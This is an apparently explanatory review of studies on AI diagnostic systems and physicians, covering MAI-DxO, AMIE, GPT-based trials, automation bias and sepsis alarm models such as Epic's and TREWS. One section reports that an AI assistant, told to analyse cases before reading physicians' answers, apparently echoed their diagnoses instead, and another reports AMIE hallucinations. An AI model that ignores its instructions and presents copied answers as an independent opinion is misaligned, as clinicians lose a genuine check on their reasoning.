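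Microsoft also estimated the cost of the tests each participant ordered, using standard US prices. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that MAI-DxO's tests cost between a third and a half as much as the physicians'. No hospital has realized these savings, and the estimate leaves out local prices and many delays. Physicians who cannot examine a patient may also order tests they would otherwise skip.

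### Seventy-six emergency patients in Boston

Another study in *Science*, covered in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), tested a reasoning model from OpenAI on the records of real past patients from the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess. The model suggested diagnoses at three moments, from triage (the first assessment on arrival) to admission. At triage, it was correct in 67.1% of 76 cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for two physicians.

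This test is harder than MIRA's in one respect, because its records were not limited to eight conditions. But the samples are small. The model solved 51 cases and the better physician solved 42, a difference of 12 percentage points. If the two scores were independent, the 95% interval for that difference would run from about −4 to 27 points. A paired analysis of the same cases could narrow the interval, but two physicians are too few to represent the profession.

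The model also had no part in gathering the information. Triage staff had already decided what to ask the patient, what to measure and what to write down, so the model's score at triage depends partly on their work.

MIRA's cases and Microsoft's emergency cases also come from this hospital, so three teams have tested their systems on emergency records from one institution. Because that institution has its own patients and record-keeping habits, the three results support one another less than results from three different hospitals would.

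### Agents with real people and everyday symptoms

*SymptomAI* (2026) reports a study of 13,917 conversations in which volunteers from the public described their symptoms to an agent built on Google's Gemini. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the agent, ranging from one that followed a structured interview with standard medical questions to one that chose its questions freely.

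These people described symptoms in their own words rather than repeating a doctor's summary, and they were not chosen for their eventual diagnosis, such as appendicitis. The study is therefore much closer to how people would use such an agent at home.

It is hard to tell whether the agent was right. For an analysis of the full group, the researchers used SymptomAI's own top diagnosis as the reference and compared it with more than 500,000 days of data from wearable devices. Diagnoses of acute respiratory infection shared trends with the wearable signals. This is some evidence that the agent was detecting real illness, but a change in a wearable signal cannot confirm an individual diagnosis or reveal a serious condition that the agent missed. The randomized comparison was between versions of the agent, so it does not show whether any version was better than seeing a clinician.

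### Why the gap does not predict the gain

Each set-up leaves out a different part of clinical work.

| Set-up | What the AI works from | Main parts of care left out |
|---|---|---|
| MIRA | A simulated patient and recorded results | Taking a history from a real person, examining them, seeing whether treatment works |
| MAI-DxO | Case details that another AI supplies on request | The same, and deciding on treatment |
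| Boston emergency records | Notes that staff had already made | Choosing the questions and tests |
| SymptomAI | People describing their own symptoms | Examination, tests and treatment |

Comparing AI with physicians working separately also doesn't measure what a clinic would gain from adopting the AI. The clinic already has physicians and wants to know how many of their mistakes the AI would prevent.

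Suppose a clinic's physicians diagnose 900 of 1,000 patients correctly, and the AI is right about 60 of the 100 they get wrong. The physicians accept its suggestion in half of those 60 cases, correcting 30 diagnoses, but they also abandon 10 correct diagnoses for wrong AI suggestions. The net gain is 20 patients in 1,000, or 2 percentage points. That could be well worth having, but it is a small fraction of the 47-point gap on the journal's cases.

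The gap shrinks partly because most patients are easier to diagnose than the cases in medical journals, so physicians make fewer errors that need correcting. As in Nairobi, clinicians may also not follow good advice, and better decisions may not lead to better recovery.

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with real patients. Libnanews describes a prospective study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will interact directly with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of independent physicians. The study would test whether the system can take a history from a real patient, which the simulation does not, but it would not measure what happens when a physician uses the system.

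### When a veto makes the answer worse

These limits are reasons to doubt that the AI's lead would carry over to a clinic, but they aren't evidence that a physician's review would improve its answers. If an agent is right far more often than the person checking it, many of that person's changes could be mistakes.

Let p be the share of cases the AI gets right. A physician with a veto corrects a share c of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones. Accuracy after the review is:

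p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c

This is higher than p only if c/s is greater than p/(1 − p). The more accurate the AI, the better the physician must be at telling its right answers from its wrong ones:

| Test | AI's accuracy | Minimum c/s for a veto to help |
|---|---|---|
| MIRA, 311 cases | 87.8% | 7.2 |
| MAI-DxO, journal cases | 83.2% | 5.0 |
| MAI-DxO, emergency cases | 80.3% | 4.1 |
| OpenAI model, triage | 67.1% | 2.0 |

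A physician who overrules 1 in 20 of MIRA's correct diagnoses would have to correct at least 36% of its wrong ones to keep overall accuracy from falling. That is a demanding standard for someone working from the same record as MIRA. In Google's study of later review, physicians' edits worsened guardrailed AMIE's list of diagnoses more often than they improved it.

The calculation treats all errors as equal, which favors using the AI without oversight. A physician who prevents one fatal mistake may do more good than harm even after spoiling several diagnoses that would not have changed the treatment. A physician at the bedside can also notice things missing from the record, such as a patient looking much sicker than expected from the numbers, and this should raise c. If the AI is less accurate with real patients than with simulated ones, the minimum falls. The head-to-head comparisons cannot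 show whether oversight helps, because the physicians in them worked without seeing the AI's answers, so neither c nor s could be measured.

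## Experiments on physicians who diagnose with AI advice

To study how physicians use AI advice, researchers usually give them vignettes, which are short written cases that include the history, examination and early test results. Some physicians work alone and others with AI advice, and blinded experts score their answers. Vignettes don't test how physicians gather information, but they isolate the step on which human-in-the-loop oversight depends, when a clinician decides whether the advice is right.

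### The 2024 ChatGPT trial

The best-known of these experiments tested GPT-4 in late 2023, so it is now mostly of historical interest. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes. All could use their normal resources, such as Google and the reference site UpToDate, and a random half could also use ChatGPT. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps.

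UVA Health's *Does AI Improve Doctors’ Diagnoses?* reports that physicians' median score was 76.3% with ChatGPT and 73.7% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). When the researchers gave the same cases to ChatGPT themselves, it scored about 92%.

Andrew Parsons, one of the researchers, told UVA Health that adding a physician had reduced accuracy. The trial doesn't quite show this, because the physicians never saw the ChatGPT answers that scored 92%. They wrote their own questions and worked with the replies. The 92% also comes from only three runs through six cases, and the model's lead over unassisted physicians could plausibly be between 2 and 30 percentage points.

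Poor prompting is one explanation for the gap. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts, whereas the physicians had no training in prompting. Physicians who already used chatbots more than once a month gained 5 points from ChatGPT and the rest gained about zero, but the intervals are too wide to confirm a difference.

Physicians may also have received correct advice and overruled it. Goh and colleagues saved the chats but did not report how often this happened.

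Another possibility is that the scoring favored the model. Of the 19 points available per case, 12 were for findings that supported or opposed the three diagnoses, and only 2 were for the final diagnosis. A model fills in every box, while a physician with ten minutes per case may leave out findings that seem obvious. The gap between the model's 92% and the physicians' 74% is about 3.5 points out of 19, so fuller lists of findings could account for all of it. On the final diagnosis alone, the odds of an answer that was at least partly correct were 1.9 times as high with ChatGPT (0.9 to 4.0). The trial therefore does not rule out a useful benefit on the final diagnosis, the part of the task that matters most to patients.

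### AI first or AI second

Several of the same researchers then built a version of GPT-4 to work with physicians. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested it with 70 US physicians, nearly all internists, using the same six vignettes and scoring rules.

In the "AI second" arm, physicians answered the case with their usual resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. The system produced its own analysis, followed by a table that listed each candidate diagnosis, its source (physician, AI or both) and a short critique. Physicians could discuss the case with the system before keeping or changing each answer. In the "AI first" arm, physicians pasted in the case and read the AI's five diagnoses and seven next steps before writing anything. They could also use the comparison table, but didn't have to.

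| | Average score | Gain over physicians without AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% | |
| AI second | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI first | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |
| AI alone, 30 answers | 87% | |

The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first arm scored 8.9 points higher than the AI-second arm. The AI-second arm gained 14.9 points on these items after seeing the advice, about twice its overall gain, so the AI did more than help physicians complete their lists of findings. In that arm, scores on these items rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

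The "without AI" row shows the AI-second physicians' first answers, not a separate group, so part of their gain may have come from taking a second look at the case. They don't seem to have held back on the first attempt, since unassisted physicians in the 2024 trial scored almost the same.

In the journal version, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett and colleagues credit the gain to tailoring the model for collaboration. They may be right, but neither arm used ordinary ChatGPT, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the tailoring from that of other changes since 2023. For example, 39% of physicians in this trial used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier one.

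### A second opinion that was not independent

Under the system's instructions, the AI was supposed to analyze each case before considering the physician's answers. After reading some of the transcripts, the researchers suspected that it wasn't doing so, and they compared 29 cases from each arm. In the AI-second arm, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases. When the AI had seen only the vignette, its list included all three of an AI-second physician's diagnoses for the same case just 3% of the time.

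This weakens the value of a second opinion. Two doctors who agree have some reason to be more confident if they reached the diagnosis separately, but their agreement adds little if the second read the first one's notes and repeated them. A physician who started with a wrong diagnosis may then become more confident in it. The sample was small and the analysis unplanned, but the difference is large. A developer could avoid the problem by sending the model only the case and adding the physician's answers after the model completes its list.

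Showing physicians the AI's answer first creates the opposite risk, that they will rely on it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own view. Everett and colleagues found that this order did not lower physicians' scores overall, probably because the AI's answers were usually better than the physicians' own. With a less accurate model, the same deference could lower physicians' scores.

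### AMIE as an adviser to cardiologists

Six vignettes are limited evidence for any conclusion. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) used the test results of 107 consecutive patients from a Stanford center for inherited heart disease. Two of nine general cardiologists assessed each patient's results, one with help from the language model AMIE. AMIE received only the written test reports. The cardiologist using it could read its assessment, question it by chat and look at the original scans. A specialist in inherited heart disease then judged the two assessments without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE.

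| Specialists' judgment, 107 patients | With AMIE | Without AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Better assessment overall (22 ties) | 50 (46.7%) | 35 (32.7%) |
| Contains a clinically significant error | 14 (13.1%) | 26 (24.3%) |
| Leaves out important content | 19 (17.8%) | 40 (37.4%) |

Completeness improved the most, as it did for the notes in Nairobi. In their comments, the specialists also criticized some AMIE-assisted assessments for too much detail and for overreaching in diagnosis.

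In 6.5% of cases, the cardiologists reported a hallucination that was probably clinically significant. In another kind of error, AMIE attributed a difference between two measurements of a patient's heart function to a mistake in one of them. AMIE had not been given the dates. The cardiologist checked the chart and found that both measurements were right and that they differed because the patient had received treatment between the two scans.

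O'Sullivan and colleagues are reassured by the cardiologists' ability to spot most hallucinations. But the 6.5% counts only the hallucinations the cardiologists noticed, so it doesn't measure what share they missed. Some of the errors in the 14 flawed assessments may have started as hallucinations they missed. The specialists also compared the cardiologists' assessments only with each other, not with AMIE's drafts, so the trial cannot show whether the cardiologists made the drafts better or worse.

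The conditions suited AMIE in other ways. The patients had already had many of the relevant tests, nobody had to take a history, and the specialist raters came from the center where the researchers had refined AMIE's prompts.

### Correct suggestions that physicians did not use

A kidney disease trial gives the clearest count of how often participants failed to use good AI advice. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) recruited 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists in France, who gave 556 answers to complex cases. Forty-four participants worked without AI. The other 53 answered each case, saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could then revise their answer.

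Participants with AI included the correct diagnosis in their top three diagnoses 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for those without it. GPT-5 alone did so 77.1% of the time, so participants with AI could have scored about 20 points higher by copying all its suggestions.

In 178 answers, the participant was wrong at first and GPT-5's suggestion was right. Participants corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 wrong. Poor prompting cannot explain the 93 errors, because nobody had to write a prompt. This makes it more likely that overruled advice also contributed to the 2024 results.

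Bentegeac and colleagues suggest that better interfaces and training could help. They cite a trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, in which physicians who had taken an AI literacy course scored 71.4% with an LLM and 42.6% without it. Because all 60 participants had taken the course, the trial measured the effect of having the LLM and can't show whether the training helped.

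In the nephrology trial, participants in the AI arm got only 25.4% of cases right before they saw the AI's suggestion, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI. They may have put less effort into a first answer they knew they could change. The 20-point difference between the groups is therefore a fairer estimate of the benefit than the 32-point rise within the AI arm. Even the 20-point estimate may be too high, because the group without AI had no reference works to consult.

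The other figure, that only 1 of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion, may overstate how well participants resisted bad advice. The 69 appears to be the total number of answers that were right at first, since it is about a quarter of the AI arm's answers. Some of those participants would have seen a correct suggestion, which could hardly mislead them. Among those who saw an incorrect one, the share who gave in could be a good deal higher than 1 in 69.

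*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports that 435 of 1,680 diagnoses changed from wrong to right after physicians saw an LLM's answer, and none changed from right to wrong. This is reassuring about the advice those physicians received, but it is little evidence of how they would handle a model that was often wrong.

### Advice with deliberate errors

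In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six vignettes between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. One group could consult unaltered ChatGPT-4o recommendations. The other group's recommendations contained errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases. Physicians could ignore the recommendations, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted them.

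The physicians' average diagnostic score was 84.9% when all the AI advice was sound and 73.3% when it was flawed in three of the six cases, an adjusted loss of 14 points (8.3 to 19.7). Their top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an adjusted loss of 18 points. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, flawed advice lowered the diagnostic score by about 28 points in the other three.

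The paper attributes the loss to automation bias, but some of it probably reflects the missing benefit of correct advice. Suppose a physician would score 65% alone and 85% with correct advice. If the advice is wrong and the physician sensibly ignores it, the score is 65%, which is 20 points below the comparison group even though the physician was not misled. A third group with no AI would have separated this missing benefit from the harm done by wrong advice.

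A follow-up trial tested a way to reduce automation bias. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three LLMs from different families supplied the ratings. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (1.4 to 13.9).

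Both groups faced the same errors, so this comparison is cleaner than the one in the 2025 trial. It is unclear whether the warnings would work as well on a model's natural mistakes. Other LLMs may easily spot an error that a researcher has inserted, but a case hard enough to mislead one model may also mislead the models checking its answer.

### Who is most easily misled

The clearest evidence on experience comes from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

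| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment tested how people respond to supposed AI advice under conditions that encouraged trust, so the drop in accuracy may not be the same size with a real product.

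Less experienced readers may also benefit most from AI. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers improved the most with AI. A hospital that withheld AI from its juniors to protect them from wrong advice would therefore also deny correct advice to the people it helps most.

A hospital also cannot count on physicians to notice a faulty system from patients' outcomes. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which an AI's classification of patients into two groups was wrong, and a treatment worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups. Physicians kept trusting the classification even though the results they saw contradicted it. When the treatment worked for no one, they failed to notice that too.

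### Opposite failures behind the same agreement rate

Physicians can fail by accepting wrong advice or by rejecting right advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarizes a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, who calls the second failure automation neglect. His team studied 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. By one standard measure, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them, yet AI assistance did not improve their average accuracy because they gave its output too little weight. Both failures can occur in the same place. Health workers in Kano followed helpful and unhelpful recommendations at nearly the same rate, and officers in Nairobi did not use much of the sound advice in red alerts.

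A hospital can easily measure how often its physicians agree with the AI, but that number cannot tell it which problem it has. Suppose two clinics each see 100 patients, and physicians who reject a wrong suggestion always find the right diagnosis themselves:

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| AI's suggestion is right | 70 | 90 |
| Right suggestions accepted | 70 | 80 |
| Right suggestions rejected | 0 | 10 |
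| Wrong suggestions accepted | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 20 | 10 |
| **Agreement with the AI** | **80** | **80** |
| Correct final diagnoses | 90 | 90 |

Physicians in each clinic agree with the AI 80% of the time and diagnose 90 of 100 cases correctly. Clinic A's ten mistakes all come from accepting wrong advice, while Clinic B's all come from rejecting correct advice. Urging physicians to be more skeptical would therefore help Clinic A but could harm Clinic B.

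Agreement rates from live care don't separate good AI suggestions from clinicians' deference to bad ones. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review, reports on a study of 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. The clinicians had access to the list when they chose, so that figure includes both.

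Even agreement with a wrong suggestion doesn't prove that the AI caused the error, because people and models can make the same mistake independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured this overlap in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients, while an AI assistant generated suggestions that the doctors could see in only some consultations. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the correct one 74.6% of the time when they could see the suggestions and 62.3% of the time when they couldn't.

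When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its advice gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not. Most of the errors that look like deference would therefore have happened anyway, and the 17-point difference could be due to chance. The cases were deliberately difficult, which probably increased the number of shared errors. One of the three authors is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

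To separate the two failures, a study needs cases with known answers and separate counts for right and wrong advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports such a study of 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases. Some had no AI, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The ranges in the table depend on whether the AI's explanation was correct.

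| Format of advice | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a brief reason | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 91% to 94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the ranked list did worst on both measures. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning diagnosed 12.2 percentage points more cases correctly than the group without AI (5.3 to 19.2), while the other formats did not clearly improve accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether to trust the AI's diagnosis.

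The evidence for that mechanism is weaker than it appears in the table. Each format was wrong on only four to seven cases, and not always the same ones, so one or two persuasive errors could have produced much of the difference. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, and on cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong, the step-by-step group (94.0%) did no better than the ranked-list group (95.8%). Explanations also gave little protection in an earlier experiment, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7% with advice from a deliberately biased model and to 63.9% when the advice came with explanations, a difference that could be due to chance.

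## Hospital alarms for sepsis and deterioration

The physicians in these experiments knew advice was coming and had time to read it. On a hospital ward, an alarm about one patient often reaches a nurse or doctor who is busy with another. Much of the software behind these alarms monitors patients for sepsis, which can kill within hours and responds best to early antibiotics and fluids. Hospitals have used this software for years, so researchers have been able to test the same model at several institutions.

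### From vital signs to an alarm

The risk scores behind these alarms use a patient's vital signs, laboratory results, past illnesses and sometimes nurses' notes. The software recalculates the score, often on a scale from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes to an hour. Each hospital sets its own threshold for an alarm. A lower threshold catches more patients who are getting worse but also produces more false alarms.

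Hospitals differ in who, if anyone, must respond to an alarm. In San Diego, a nurse receives the alarm and decides whether to call a physician. At five hospitals affiliated with Johns Hopkins, clinicians open a page in the patient's record and enter their evaluation. Another system only displays a color in the chart, and nobody has to acknowledge it.

Most of the AI systems in use are predictive models of this kind. CDC's *Sepsis Program Activities in Acute Care Hospitals* reports that in 2022, 65% of US hospitals used simpler alerts, based on a fixed checklist of signs of inflammation. Agents are rare in this field. Xu and colleagues suggest that agents could help anticipate sepsis, but none of the 29 agents in their evidence map is a sepsis monitor.

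### One model in two hospitals

A model's sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition that it flags. Its specificity is the share of patients without the condition that it leaves alone. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients:

| | Hospital A: 10% have sepsis | Hospital B: 2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
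| True alarms | 80 | 16 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 47% | 14% |

A nurse who answers an alarm finds sepsis almost half the time in Hospital A, but about one time in seven in Hospital B. The model is equally good at both hospitals at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it, but Hospital B has far fewer patients with sepsis and slightly more who can trigger a false alarm. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a real example close to Hospital B, in which 3.3% of patients had sepsis and 14.5% of alarms were true.

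False alarms also make staff less likely to respond to true ones, a problem known as alarm fatigue. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that in 2023, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from a widely used sepsis model. The model in Hospital B flags 16 of the 20 patients with sepsis, but if staff answered 13% of alarms at random, they would respond to alarms for about 2 of them. Clinicians in Nairobi also left many alerts unresolved, but most of the advice in those alerts was sound.

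The example assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same at every hospital. External validation checks this assumption by testing a model at institutions other than those where it was built.

### The first Epic model

Epic Systems makes the medical record software that many US hospitals use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted. Studies usually report such a model's accuracy as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random patient with sepsis has a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

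*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). These counts imply that about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Only 183 of the flagged patients had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert could have improved.

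Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition relied on billing codes, which are imprecise. Epic responded, in a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses because it would reduce false alarms. A higher threshold would also have made the model miss more than the 67% of cases it already missed.

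A deeper problem was that the model's inputs included clinicians' orders, such as antibiotics, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), tested for this in 77,582 hospitalizations by discarding the later scores.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alarms that were true |
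|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians also began tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of these hospitalizations, so before clinicians had acted, a patient with an alarm was about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient. The test may slightly understate the model's performance, because it uses each patient's highest score, and patients who never developed sepsis usually had more hours in which to reach a high one. Even so, the model seems to have mostly flagged patients whom clinicians already suspected of having sepsis.

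The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients.

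This complicates the example of Hospitals A and B. More sepsis should mean that more alarms are true, but hospitals with more sepsis also tend to have patients whose sepsis is harder to recognize. With only nine hospitals, the study could not easily separate the effects of sepsis, cancer and other illnesses, which tend to occur together.

The clinical variables associated with sepsis can differ even between departments of one hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* found that 95.1% of the variables it examined were significantly associated with sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Some of that gap could reflect different numbers of patients, but in some departments common warning signs such as a high white cell count did not distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it.

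### More alerts during the pandemic

A model can also become less accurate at a hospital where it already works, because the patients or the way staff treat them have changed. This is called model drift. A frequently cited example comes from the first weeks of COVID-19. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compares the number of alerts from the Epic model before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case.

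Three weeks before the first case, the 24 hospitals together had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, alerts had risen by 43% to 1,363 a day, even though the number of patients had fallen by 35% to 6,634. The share of patients with an alert had risen from 9% to 21%. Two weeks later, there were 1,504 alerts a day.

Hospitals had canceled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That can explain why a higher share of patients had alerts, but not why the total number of alerts rose, since having fewer healthy patients doesn't create new alerts. The additional alerts must have come from new patients or from higher scores among those who stayed.

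Xu and colleagues cite the 43% as an example of drift, but the study did not measure accuracy. More than a quarter of patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many of the alerts may have correctly identified patients in danger. The alerts could still have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis, whose usual treatment includes antibiotics.

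The University of Michigan paused the sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses said there were too many. A hospital can count alerts every day, but to check whether they are still accurate, it has to establish which patients had sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, argues in University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that hospitals need to plan for surges in alerts, because even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only a limited number.

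### The second Epic model

Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals can tune using data from their own past patients. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 healthcare organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still had the original. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version in live use across 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. This time, the results supported the developer's claim. To compare the sites, the researchers set each one's threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

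| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Alarms that were true | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The model flagged 12% of patients without sepsis in Oregon and 4% at MetroHealth. A larger share of Oregon's alarms were still correct, because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

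The sepsis rate is only part of the explanation. Michigan had more sepsis than Emory or MetroHealth, but its alarms were the least likely to be true. If the model had been as specific there as at MetroHealth, about 39% of Michigan's alarms would have been true instead of 13%. The model did better where more cases began in the emergency department, probably because sepsis that develops during a hospital stay is harder to predict.

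A hospital also can't safely copy another's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have had fewer false alarms but caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, they made up 30% of sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would reduce the share caught there from 60% to about 42%.

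The new version is better than the old one at flagging patients before clinicians act. Its AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test. In patients it correctly flagged, its typical lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan.

Alarm fatigue remains a risk because staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeats for eight hours after each alert substantially reduced the total, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

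The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. In live use, an alarm could prompt a doctor to order both and then be counted as correct, which would inflate the model's apparent accuracy. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small because sepsis rates did not change after the switch. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found that the accuracy and warning time of another model varied substantially with the definition of sepsis.

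The study did not test whether patients did better, and few studies of sepsis alarms measure outcomes. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of systems for emergency care, found that only 3 of 11 studies had measured what happened after hospitals started using an alarm. In one of the three, a randomized trial in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with the alarm, compared with about 60% without it.

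### Fast responses at five hospitals

Another study in that review examines the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins. HealthDay's *Early Warning System Can Identify Sepsis Patients* reports that TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The main analysis included 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics.

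When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the patient's risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) than when nobody did, or 18.7% lower in relative terms. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) reports these figures, which are adjusted for how ill the patients were.

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that clinicians evaluated 89% of 31,591 TREWS alerts, 73% of them within three hours, whereas the response rate for most systems is 6% to 45%. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. Early users had asked for alerts they could verify at the bedside, so in at least one hospital TREWS raised an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared. This lost some warning time but made staff more likely to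 believe the alerts.

In interviews at that hospital, 20 physicians and nurses described TREWS as a second pair of eyes. Most didn't understand how the model worked, but this didn't bother them much. They trusted it because colleagues recommended it and because they had watched it perform. Some worried that others would stop assessing patients for themselves.

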